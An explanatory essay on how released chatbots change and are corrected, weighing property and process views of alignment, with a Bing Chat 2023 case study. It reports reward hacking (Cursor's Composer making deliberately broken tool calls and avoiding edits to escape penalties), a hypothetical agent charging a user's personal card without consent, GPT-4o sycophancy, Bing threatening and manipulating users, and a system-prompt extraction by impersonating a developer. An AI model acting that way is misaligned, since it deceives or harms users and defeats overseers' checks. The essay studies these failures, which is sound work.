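# When released chatbots go wrong and are corrected: what the episodes show about alignment as a process

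## What can change in a chatbot after it is released?

A chatbot is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) together with the software that feeds it a user's messages and shows its replies. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok can behave differently from one week to the next while keeping the same name. That matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because it is easy to assume that developers settle alignment before release.

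OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to GPT-5.2, one of the models behind ChatGPT, between 10 January and 10 February 2026. The company first shortened how long the "Thinking" version reasons before answering, and by mistake did the same for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting. Twelve days later it rewrote the "Instant" version's standing instructions to make it more conversational. In early February it cut the standard thinking time again, restored the Extended setting a day later, and then updated the Instant model. The first four changes altered settings and instructions around the model, and only the last updated the model itself.

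### How developers train a model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast body of books, websites and papers, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) better. For a text of T tokens, the procedure minimises the loss

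$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the words that really came next. The result has grammar and general knowledge, but it only continues text and is poor at following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning deals with that. Developers train the model further on example requests paired with good responses, which people or existing models have written.

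The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Each score is called a reward signal, and developers combine several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like the answer.

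The weight given to each training signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In an invented example, a blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the blunt answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training will push the model towards flattery although nobody asked for it.

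### The layers, from slowest to fastest

A new round of training is usually the slowest way to change a released chatbot, and only someone who holds the model's weights can do it. *Post-training*, which covers everything after pretraining, takes much less time than pretraining itself. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, gives about 47 days for pretraining and 9 for post-training on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Updates to a released chatbot therefore tend to repeat only the later stages. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new post-training. Such training has side effects, including what Chen and colleagues describe as "catastrophic forgetting", a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when a model learns new ones.

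A developer can undo an update with a rollback, which puts an earlier version of a model, prompt or setting back into service. Rolling back a model is possible only if the developer has kept the old version and can still serve it to everyone. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The restored version still has whatever faults it had before. A rollback also does not remove text that the withdrawn version has already written, some of which may be in the training data of its successors.

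The developer's training staff can quickly edit the mix of reward signals, but an edit has no effect until the model goes through more reinforcement learning. If they delete a signal, the habits it taught stay in the weights until further training removes them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a verbal habit had also entered the fine-tuning data, and the next model had begun training before anyone found the cause.

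One company has made both of these layers fast. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the makers of the coding tool Cursor turn users' reactions to their Composer model into reward signals, retrain the model, test it and release the result, as often as every five hours. The signals were still hard to design. The team at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts earned no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The team saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

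The harness is the software around the model that manages its memory, tools, settings and prompts. Product engineers change it through ordinary software releases, over hours or days, and undo a change by restoring the old code or value. These changes don't alter the model, so their effect on its behavior ends when the old setting is restored, but restoring it doesn't repair work that users did in the meantime. The accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended setting lasted 25 days. A harness may also contain a router, which chooses the model that will answer. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had picked.

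The software that runs the model on its processors can also fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes how such bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's model, in August and September 2025. The degradation at first looked like normal variation.

Some chatbots save facts and preferences from a user's earlier conversations and supply them to the model in later ones. This memory is separate for each user, who can change the bot's behaviour towards them within a single chat and can delete what it has saved. Rolling back the model does not clear the memory. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that past conversations, and the background they have shared, can carry over to new models, so someone who spent weeks with a flattering version may bring part of that history to its replacement.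 OpenAI saw memory worsen the effects of sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them) in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly, so it is uncertain how much this matters.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. Anthropic puts one at the start of every conversation in its own apps and revises it from time to time, according to its page *System prompts*. Those revisions do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Those companies can write their own system prompts. An edit needs no training, so it can take effect within hours or less. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI edited the prompt on a Sunday night and began the slower rollback on the Monday. This ease also makes it easier to change a prompt without proper review. At about 3:15 one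 morning in May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the instructions of its Grok bot without the required review, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

Restoring the old prompt text completely undoes an edit's effect on the model, because prompts don't change the weights. For the same reason, a prompt that suppresses a fault leaves the tendency in the weights, and the fault can return when someone removes the line.

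The live content that the model reads while answering (web pages, search results, files and messages) changes fastest of all. Anyone who writes a web page or sends an email can alter it, and the developer may never know. This layer has grown. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 include a connection to users' iCloud mail and calendars, and since September some connected apps have been able to start an automated task when something in them changes. A developer can block or filter a bad source but usually cannot correct it, and blocking it does not remove memories the chatbot saved or undo actions it took based on what it read.

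### Why the name is a poor guide

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects what users see and is not publicly disclosed. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight kept public release notes, but these recorded launches and prices far more reliably than changes in behaviour, and only two companies flagged changes relevant to safety. Seven of the nine also ran a comparable chat app, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version of the model the app used. The label "deepseek-chat", which the Chinese company DeepSeek offers to programmers, pointed to ten successive releases over nineteen months.

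A Princeton-led audit found a large change in the version of ChatGPT-5 available through the API between August and early October 2025. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudo-science, and graded the chatbot's replies over twenty turns. In August, the chatbot showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In early October, under the same name, the proportions had reversed. The comparison rests on fourteen opening prompts and on grades from another model. But GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a change in the test itself probably doesn't explain the reversal. The cause may be an update OpenAI announced on 3 October to improve GPT-5's responses to people in distress.

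The audit also found that a model's behaviour depended on how people accessed it. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat app, although OpenAI offers that API version as a match for the one in the app. Researchers mostly test through the API, while most of the public uses the app.

### Checks before an update and signals after it

Developers try to catch faults before release, probably with a routine much like the one OpenAI described in May 2025. OpenAI's staff run offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts without live users, for skills such as mathematics and coding and for personality. Experienced employees also talk to the new model and judge how it feels, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests follow, and failing them can block a launch. At that time, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious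 users, so a model that harmed a well-meaning user by agreeing with them could pass. The last step is an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's.

A fixed set of prompts can reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and an A/B test measures what users like, which is not always good for them. Expert testers can notice unexpected problems, but developers can easily overrule their impressions with numbers, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. Some developers therefore treat the release itself as a further test. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem on faults in its coding tool, promises gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the company releases it more widely.

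After release, the fastest signals of a problem are automatic. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model after less than a week because monitoring software had detected a rise in flagged content. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also arrive immediately and in great numbers, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that developers train on them as well. If ratings have pushed a model towards flattery, the same ratings will not show that anything is wrong.

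Written reports contain more detail, and Anthropic says that users who sent them or posted reproducible examples online made its Claude Code repairs possible. Social media and the press quickly publicize striking cases but give little idea of how common they are. Independent testers could measure that, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it.

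### What counts as a regression

A behavioural regression is a change after release that makes a system behave worse by a standard its developer or users already held. An improvement on average does not rule one out. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. One of their examples is the loudest animal on Earth, which changed between two versions of the Qwen model from the blue whale, the correct answer in that test, to the howler monkey. They define the negative flip rate as

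$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[c_{\text{new}}=0 \mid c_{\text{old}}=1],$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an update raises a score from 80 to 85 out of 100 by gaining thirteen answers and losing eight. The rate is then 8/80, or 10%, and a user who depended on those eight answers has a worse product.

Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so a few bad answers are weak evidence that a model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found that a single version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance how big a difference counts as a shift in behaviour. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives the example of three successive models that correctly advise calling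 for urgent medical help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of ten percentage points, the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift, but the rise from 85% to 90% does not. Whether a shift is good or bad has to be judged separately, against the standard in the definition.

Three other things look like regressions from the outside. One is an old fault that people may notice only when more of them use the system or somebody starts counting how often it occurs. To tell whether a fault is new, developers can run the earlier version on the same prompts, if that version still exists. OpenAI first clearly saw its models' habit of mentioning goblins after the launch of GPT-5.1, and acknowledged that it might have begun earlier.

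Users may also dislike a change that the developer intended. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that even subtle changes in tone or memory can provoke a backlash, and OpenAI let paying customers keep the previous model for three months after that update. It is hard to say whether such a change is a regression, because developers and users may judge it by different standards. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to reduce delays, accepting slightly weaker results. Users preferred the stronger results, so by their standard the change was a regression from the first day. A month later the company reversed the decision and called it the wrong trade-off.

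In an attack, a user deliberately writes prompts to draw out behaviour that the developer has tried to prevent. The system may not have changed, in which case a rollback would not help and the developer needs a new defence. But an update can weaken a defence that used to work. If the same prompts fail against the previous version and succeed against the current one, the attack has exposed a regression.

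## What do process views of alignment claim, and how could these cases test them?

Calling a change a regression requires a standard, and calling it a loss of alignment also requires an account of what alignment is, which researchers disagree about. Some hold the property view, that alignment is a feature a trained system has or lacks at a given time. Others hold the process view, that alignment is continuing work by developers, users and institutions. The choice affects where effort should go, because testing before release matters most on the property view, while monitoring and repair matter at least as much on the process view.

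### Alignment as a feature of a system

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, gave a standard definition of alignment in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He means "intent alignment", which is "the property that your AI is trying to do what you want". The definition covers what a system aims at, not how well it succeeds. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user likes them has made a mistake, but it is still aligned because it was trying to get what the user wanted.

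There are good reasons to think of alignment this way. It gives developers something to aim for in training and to test before release. It also distinguishes a well-meaning assistant that makes mistakes from one that works against its user, which matters because more knowledge would improve the first but make the second more dangerous. When an AI agent works alone for hours, nobody can correct every step, so its good behaviour has to come from the agent itself.

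Christiano's definition is hard to apply because it is unclear what "trying" means for a language model, as he accepts, and developers mostly have to judge by behaviour. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses a broader definition, under which an AI is misaligned when its behaviour is out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. The two definitions classify some faults differently. If a bug in the harness deletes half a conversation and the chatbot then ignores an instruction, its behaviour is misaligned on OpenAI's definition because it is out of line with what the user intended. But the model was not trying to do anything else, so on Christiano's definition it is no less aligned than before.

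### Alignment as continuing work

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers, mainly from 2019 to January 2024, in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They criticise researchers for often treating alignment as a static, one-way task of fitting AI to people who don't change. In their "bidirectional" alternative, developers and users fit AI to human values, while people learn to understand, criticise and work with AI and adapt to it. People's aims may change as they use these systems, so a model could become misaligned with its users even if nobody altered it. The review organises existing research and does not measure how often this happens.

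Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, go further and define alignment as "the ongoing, interactive process" through which people and AI systems develop, maintain and repair shared understanding, appropriate agency and well-calibrated reliance. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a flight. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent uses the user's personal card, saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent completed the task, but the user never agreed to pay that way. Long and Chilton want agents and users to settle such questions as they arise. A defender of the property view could reply that an aligned agent would have asked first, so the example fits either view.

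Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make an argument about evidence. They write the behaviour of a released system as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (prompt, memory, tools, retrieved text and interface) and C is the context, including the users, the task and the arrangements for oversight. They imagine two medical systems built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. M is identical in both, so no test of M alone can reveal the difference.

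One experiment tested three models with four kinds of scaffolding, in 180 conversations. One scaffold instructed the model to help users check its answers. On a scale from 0 to 2 for that kind of help, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.42 to 2.00 with this scaffold, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore have no effect on the model that replaces it.

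This supports only part of the process view. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that models have properties worth testing, and a developer could answer their argument by testing the whole system. The same is true of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument about safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that a phishing email is just an ordinary email with a link to a harmful page, and the model writing the email has no access to that page. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to other failures. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, recommends deciding case by case whether to intervene in the model, the system or the setting.

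Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, proposes that developers should aim for correctability instead of perfection. A correctable system meets three conditions: people can see its state, any drift produces a signal they can detect, and their adjustments move the system in the intended direction. The paper is theoretical and mostly concerns an AI whose internal modules compete for resources. Chai also argues that robust alignment must be a property of the system's internal organisation, so the paper belongs partly to the property view. The three conditions still work well as questions about a released chatbot.

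OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment". The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the mental work a person can) to arrive in a sudden jump, and it treated the systems of the time with great caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and wants to learn from each how to make the next one safe. It writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI's post setting out this view tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI also earns money from releases, which is a reason to want evidence beyond its own assurance. It still tests models before release, so it does not rely only on correcting them afterwards.

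### Three claims that can come apart

These views mix three claims, and the evidence for one may not support the others.

The descriptive claim is that a chatbot's behaviour continues to be shaped after release. If this is true, investigators should be able to trace changes in behaviour to things people did after launch, such as editing a prompt, changing a setting or adding users' ratings to the reward signals. Faults that were present at launch but noticed late would count against it. The claim is almost certainly true to some degree, because developers can change so many layers of a chatbot after release. The cases can show how much of the trouble comes from such changes, and how much influence users and institutions have on them compared with developers.

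The constitutive claim is that alignment is a continuing relation between system, users and institutions, so the model alone cannot have it. Suppose two companies run identical chatbots, with the same weights, prompts and kinds of users. One company reads complaints and can undo a bad change within a day, while the other has dismissed everyone who did that work. If the constitutive claim is right, the second company's chatbot is already less aligned, even though both chatbots give the same answers today. On the property view, the two are equally aligned today, but the second is less likely to stay that way. The property view seems clearer here, because it separates how a system behaves now from how well people could deal with a later fault.

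The cases would support the constitutive claim if a full description of the system and its replies did not settle whether it was aligned, because that also depended on what users had agreed to or come to rely on. They would count against the claim if investigators could trace each fault to a component, judge it a fault without reference to the system's relationship with its users, and fix it by changing that component. No observation can strictly refute a definition, so the cases can only show whether this one is useful.

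The reliability claim is that correction after release can be counted on to find and repair faults in time. If this is true, then even for faults that never make headlines, people should notice the fault while the harm is still small, developers should find the cause, and the repair should last. Long delays, repairs that only hide a fault, and faults that return would count against the claim.

How quickly a fault must be corrected depends on how many people it reaches and how badly it affects them. A hypothetical fault that reaches ten million people a day for three days produces 30 million person-days of exposure. That is a hundred times the 300,000 person-days produced by a fault that reaches ten thousand people a day for a month, even though the first fault was corrected sooner.

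In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) explains how a correction loop can break down. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same effect, because it removes the faults that people see and favours those they overlook. Another problem is not knowing what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly, and never think to ask whether it could become a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades to show. In the chatbot cases, signs of these problems would be a developer checking for faults with the same ratings it had used for training, or a fault that nobody had written a test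 for.

The cases can refute the reliability claim more easily than they can confirm it, because they include only faults that someone noticed. A good record with chatbots might also be weak evidence about more powerful systems. Wentworth expects the greatest danger where trial and error fails, for instance because the first serious fault leaves no chance to correct it. A more recent essay, *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, similarly argues that developers are fitting their plans to a world "missing critical feedback" and hoping that the plans will generalise. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* explores whether careful iteration could turn an AI that mostly accepts correction into one that fully does, but it says that an attempt to build such a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

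### Aligned on Monday, misaligned on Friday

Defenders of the property view can accept that chatbots change. A room has a temperature at every moment, even though a heater and an open window keep changing it. Similarly, a chatbot could be aligned on Monday and misaligned on Friday. If so, a change after release is not evidence against the property view.

This reply is correct, but it has a cost. With a time attached to each part, the formula for behaviour becomes

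$$B_t = f(M_t, S_t, C_t).$$

Suppose a chatbot's weights stay the same all week, but a prompt edit on Thursday makes it behave badly. If its alignment changed, alignment cannot have been a feature of the weights alone. Someone who sees alignment as a property rather than a process can reply that it belongs to the whole released system, weights and prompt together. That is coherent, but then testing the model before release cannot settle whether the system is aligned, and someone has to keep checking.

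The defender could instead insist that the model's alignment never changed and only the prompt was bad. This makes alignment a property of the weights alone, so a model can be aligned while the product built on it insults its users. But the state of the whole system is what matters to those users.

If alignment is treated as a property of the whole system, this view is close to the process view. The context C already includes the users and the arrangements for oversight, which are much of what process theorists care about. The remaining dispute is over the constitutive claim, that is, whether "alignment" should name a state of the system or the ongoing work of maintaining that state. The episodes are unlikely to settle this, but they can show whether a developer could safely have stopped paying attention after launch.

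### Could any case count against the process view?

A more serious objection is that no outcome could count against the process view. A fault in a chatbot is taken to show how much the process matters, and its repair by the developer to show that the process works. The view therefore cannot be used to predict which outcome to expect.

During limited internal use of a new model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, added tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The company could have drawn the same conclusion if no failures had appeared. But it also gave the reason that it had found the problems while access was still limited and could be paused. That could have turned out to be false, for instance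 if the failures had done serious damage before anyone noticed. Evidence of that kind can test the reliability claim, but the mere fact that a fault appeared and somebody responded cannot.

To meet the objection, researchers need to separate the claims and decide beforehand what would count against each. A fault that appears after an edit supports the descriptive claim, but it is also some evidence against the reliability claim, because the checks before release did not catch it. A repair supports the reliability claim only if it came in time and lasted. If a developer takes weeks to notice a fault, repairs it and then sees it return, the reliability claim has failed in that case, but the descriptive claim is not weakened.

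The property view can become just as hard to refute. Its defenders could explain any fault by saying the model was never really aligned, and any good behaviour by saying it might be hiding something. They also need to say in advance what evidence would show that a system has the property.

### Where the standard comes from

Correcting a system means making it better, so whoever corrects it needs a standard for what counts as better. If the process alone created that standard, any outcome the process settled on would count as aligned. A company could then align its chatbot by persuading users to stop complaining. Long and Chilton see this danger and deny that users' adaptation is alignment in itself. Someone who comes to expect a chatbot to remember things it cannot reliably retain has adapted to it but is worse off as a result.

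Other advocates of correction also do not claim that it can supply its own standard. Chai accepts that the framework cannot determine which values a system should serve. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment is impossible for robots that keep learning, and ask which failures a society could accept. They compare the problem to building a playground, where a builder cannot prevent every fall but can limit the height and soften the ground. They consider the remaining risk acceptable if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. People still have to decide what counts as justified, even when a system can be repaired quickly.

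Researchers often leave the standard vague. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. When annotators labelled each paper's target behaviour, the most common label was "underspecified". The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some papers may be clearer in the full text.

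Whether a chatbot counts as aligned can depend on the standard used to judge it. Shen and colleagues list six things an AI might align to: instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, the preferences a person would have if informed and rational, interests, and values. They note that people sometimes prefer things that harm them. A flattering chatbot may therefore do well by revealed preferences and badly by interests, and collecting more data on what users click will not settle which standard should count. Wentworth makes the same point about trial and error, which can be used to learn how best to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether that vote would help create the society they want.

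Defenders of the process view can reply that standards such as laws, company rules and public expectations also come from earlier arguments, and that a new fault can expose gaps in them. This seems right over the long run, but each correction still relies on a standard that people already held. For example, people knew that Grok shouldn't post hate speech before it did so. Cases are harder to judge when users and developers want different things, or when a company rewrites its rules after a complaint. One then has to ask whether the system was changed to meet the old standard or the standard was changed to fit what the system did.

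### Six facts to look for in every case

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a cybersecurity routine for handling failures to dangerous AI models. A developer decides in advance what will trigger a response and who has authority to act. It then monitors the model, corrects it when necessary, and follows up by repairing the model and learning from what happened. The correction may be a limit on some users or features, or a complete shutdown. The paper was written with catastrophic risks in mind, but the same stages suggest what to ask about ordinary faults.

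| Fact | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|
| Who noticed the fault | Whether the developer's own checks work, or it depends on users, journalists or outside researchers |
| Time to detection | How long people were exposed before the developer knew |
| Time to first mitigation | How quickly the developer could reduce the harm, even without a full repair |
| Time to full repair | How long the fault, or a temporary patch, stayed in place |
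| Whether the developer found the cause | Whether the repair addressed the fault itself or only its symptoms |
| Whether the fault returned | Whether the repair lasted, including in later models |

The times to detection, first mitigation and full repair all run from the moment the faulty change reached users. Suppose a company releases an update on 1 March, users complain on the 3rd, and staff confirm the fault on the 8th. They edit the system prompt on the 9th and replace the model on the 29th. Detection took seven days, first mitigation eight and full repair 28. Treating the first complaint as detection would give two days, even though nobody at the company recognised the fault until five days later. If a fault surfaces long after it began, its starting date may be unknown, and the times are then minimum estimates.

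An ablation, in which engineers remove one component and see whether the fault disappears, is better evidence of the cause than a plausible explanation alone. A repair that has lasted a year and through several updates has also passed a stronger test than one that has lasted a month on one model.

These facts are often hard to obtain. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods, including how to monitor incidents. Much of the evidence comes from the developers' own postmortems, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that correcting a released model can expose a company to reputational, financial and legal risks. A developer that fears those risks has reason to delay a correction and to describe the delay favourably afterwards. Where possible, the dates in a postmortem need checking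 against users' complaints and press reports from the time.

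## How did Microsoft correct Bing Chat in 2023?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that the company had fixed its Bing chatbot "in 24 hours". He was counting from one notorious conversation. A user in India had complained about the same kind of behaviour twelve weeks before the fix.

Microsoft released Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. It combined the company's search engine with an OpenAI language model, which Microsoft later identified as GPT-4, so it could search the web and discuss what it found. More than a million people from a waiting list tried it in the first two weeks, according to the Associated Press's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023).

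### What the testers met

In *Bing*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2023) collected several hostile exchanges that users had shared online. In one, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot replied that the film had not come out yet because the year was 2022. When the user said their phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus. Several messages later it wrote "You have not been a good user" and offered a button for admitting the mistake and apologising.

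Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had posed as an OpenAI developer and got the chatbot to print what looked like its system prompt. The text gave the chatbot's codename as Sydney and instructed it not to reveal that name. Other users obtained nearly the same text by different methods, so a large part of it was probably genuine. When von Hagen asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, it searched the web, found his posts about the prompt and called him a potential threat. It added that its rules were more important than not harming him.

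Technology columnist Kevin Roose described his notorious conversation with Bing Chat in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), published in The New York Times on 16 February. The chatbot called itself Sydney, described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, declared that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose had invited some of this by asking about the dark wishes of its "shadow self", but by his account the declaration of love was unprompted.

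These replies don't show that the chatbot had plans to hurt anyone. One commenter in *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a language model can produce the words of a threat without anything like a plan behind them. The original poster replied that the examples showed misalignment relative to what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. The chatbot was misaligned by OpenAI's broad definition, since no company wants its search engine to threaten customers. Whether it was misaligned by Christiano's definition depends on what the model was trying to do, if anything, and nobody knows that.

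### The complaints from India

After the scandal, Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India since late 2020. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. The bot had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta warned that the misbehaviour might be reported, the bot replied that nobody would listen. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble the ones Roose and others received. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy.

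Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that another user besides Gupta wrote that the bot should be removed or completely fixed. A support agent on the forum seemed to have no idea what the complaints were about. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, at first wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The complaints came before the launch but apparently never reached anyone who could act on them.

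It is harder to say how much those signals revealed about the product Microsoft launched in February. Parakhin described gradual changes, from an older model called Turing-Megatron to the best OpenAI had produced. Early versions of Sydney had much less personality, according to sources quoted in MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023). The hostility may therefore have begun with one of the newer models, which would make it a regression during the Indian test. But if Gupta's complaint is genuine, the fault predated the February launch, which exposed many more people to it. In that case, the fault is not evidence for the descriptive claim that behaviour continues to be shaped after release, although Microsoft's later corrections are.

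### Why long chats went wrong

Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the lessons of the first week, the night before Roose's column appeared. The company said that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft said this happened because long chats confused the model about which question it was answering and because the model tended to reflect the user's tone.

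Both causes make sense given how the chatbot worked. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety work, explains that for each reply, Bing sent the model the user's new message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's instructions and the top search results. The model then produced a likely continuation of all that text. After twenty exchanges, the conversation may be much longer than the instructions and full of questions the model has already answered. The model can then answer an old question again or lose track of which speaker said what, a common error in dialogue systems of the time. If it mixes up the speakers, it might attribute its own mistake or rudeness to the user. Repetition also leads to more repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared several times becomes a likely continuation.

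Mirroring works in a similar way. The model learned from human writing, in which an angry remark often gets an angry answer. Once a chat had turned into a quarrel, the model was likely to continue it, and each hostile reply became part of the text that the model read before writing the next. Similarly, when a user asked for dark secrets, a confession was likely to follow.

This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Von Hagen's exchange seems to have begun with the question that drew the threat, so a long chat can't explain it. The model was probably responding to what it had just read, which included rules it was supposed to keep secret and web pages about how von Hagen had exposed them. The diagnosis also doesn't explain why Bing behaved so differently from ChatGPT, which had long chats and provocative users too. ChatGPT had been public since the end of November but, as Willison noted,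 had produced nothing like the range of strange replies that Bing did within days.

Something in Bing's training or instructions probably mattered too. Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on a written prompt instead of training the model on human ratings, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. He pointed to a line in the prompt asking for "entertaining and engaging" replies. A commenter on LessWrong also argued that Bing's model had skipped that kind of training, and quoted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to integrate its technology without training it more. The warning makes the training theory more likely, but only the two companies could have confirmed it by comparing versions of the model with and without that training.

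### A healthy average

In the week of these exchanges, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given Bing's AI answers a thumbs-up. GeekWire's reporter, who was using Bing every day, found that the figure generally matched their own experience.

A high average approval rating can hide threats made to a few users. Suppose that one rated answer in a hundred was abusive and always got a thumbs-down, while 71% of the rest got a thumbs-up. The overall approval rate would be 70.3%, too close to 71% for anyone to notice the difference. A thumbs-down also doesn't show whether the chatbot threatened someone or gave an old football score. (Approval ratings misled OpenAI about GPT-4o two years later, for a different reason.) Microsoft's post also gave the fault little prominence. It discussed long chats alongside sports scores, broken links and requests to book flights, and told readers that most of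 them would not run into the problem.

### Five turns, then thirty

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Microsoft's second post titled *The new Bing & Edge* explained that after the fifth turn users would have to start a new topic, and Bing would clear the earlier conversation. The company's data showed that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The cap changed the harness, so Microsoft could introduce it quickly, and on the company's theory it kept conversations too short to confuse the model. This first mitigation came ten days after the preview began and 86 days after Gupta's complaint.

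Bing also began declining questions it had answered a week earlier. According to the Associated Press, it ended the conversation when users asked how it worked or what rules it followed. Mollman found that it did the same when they asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

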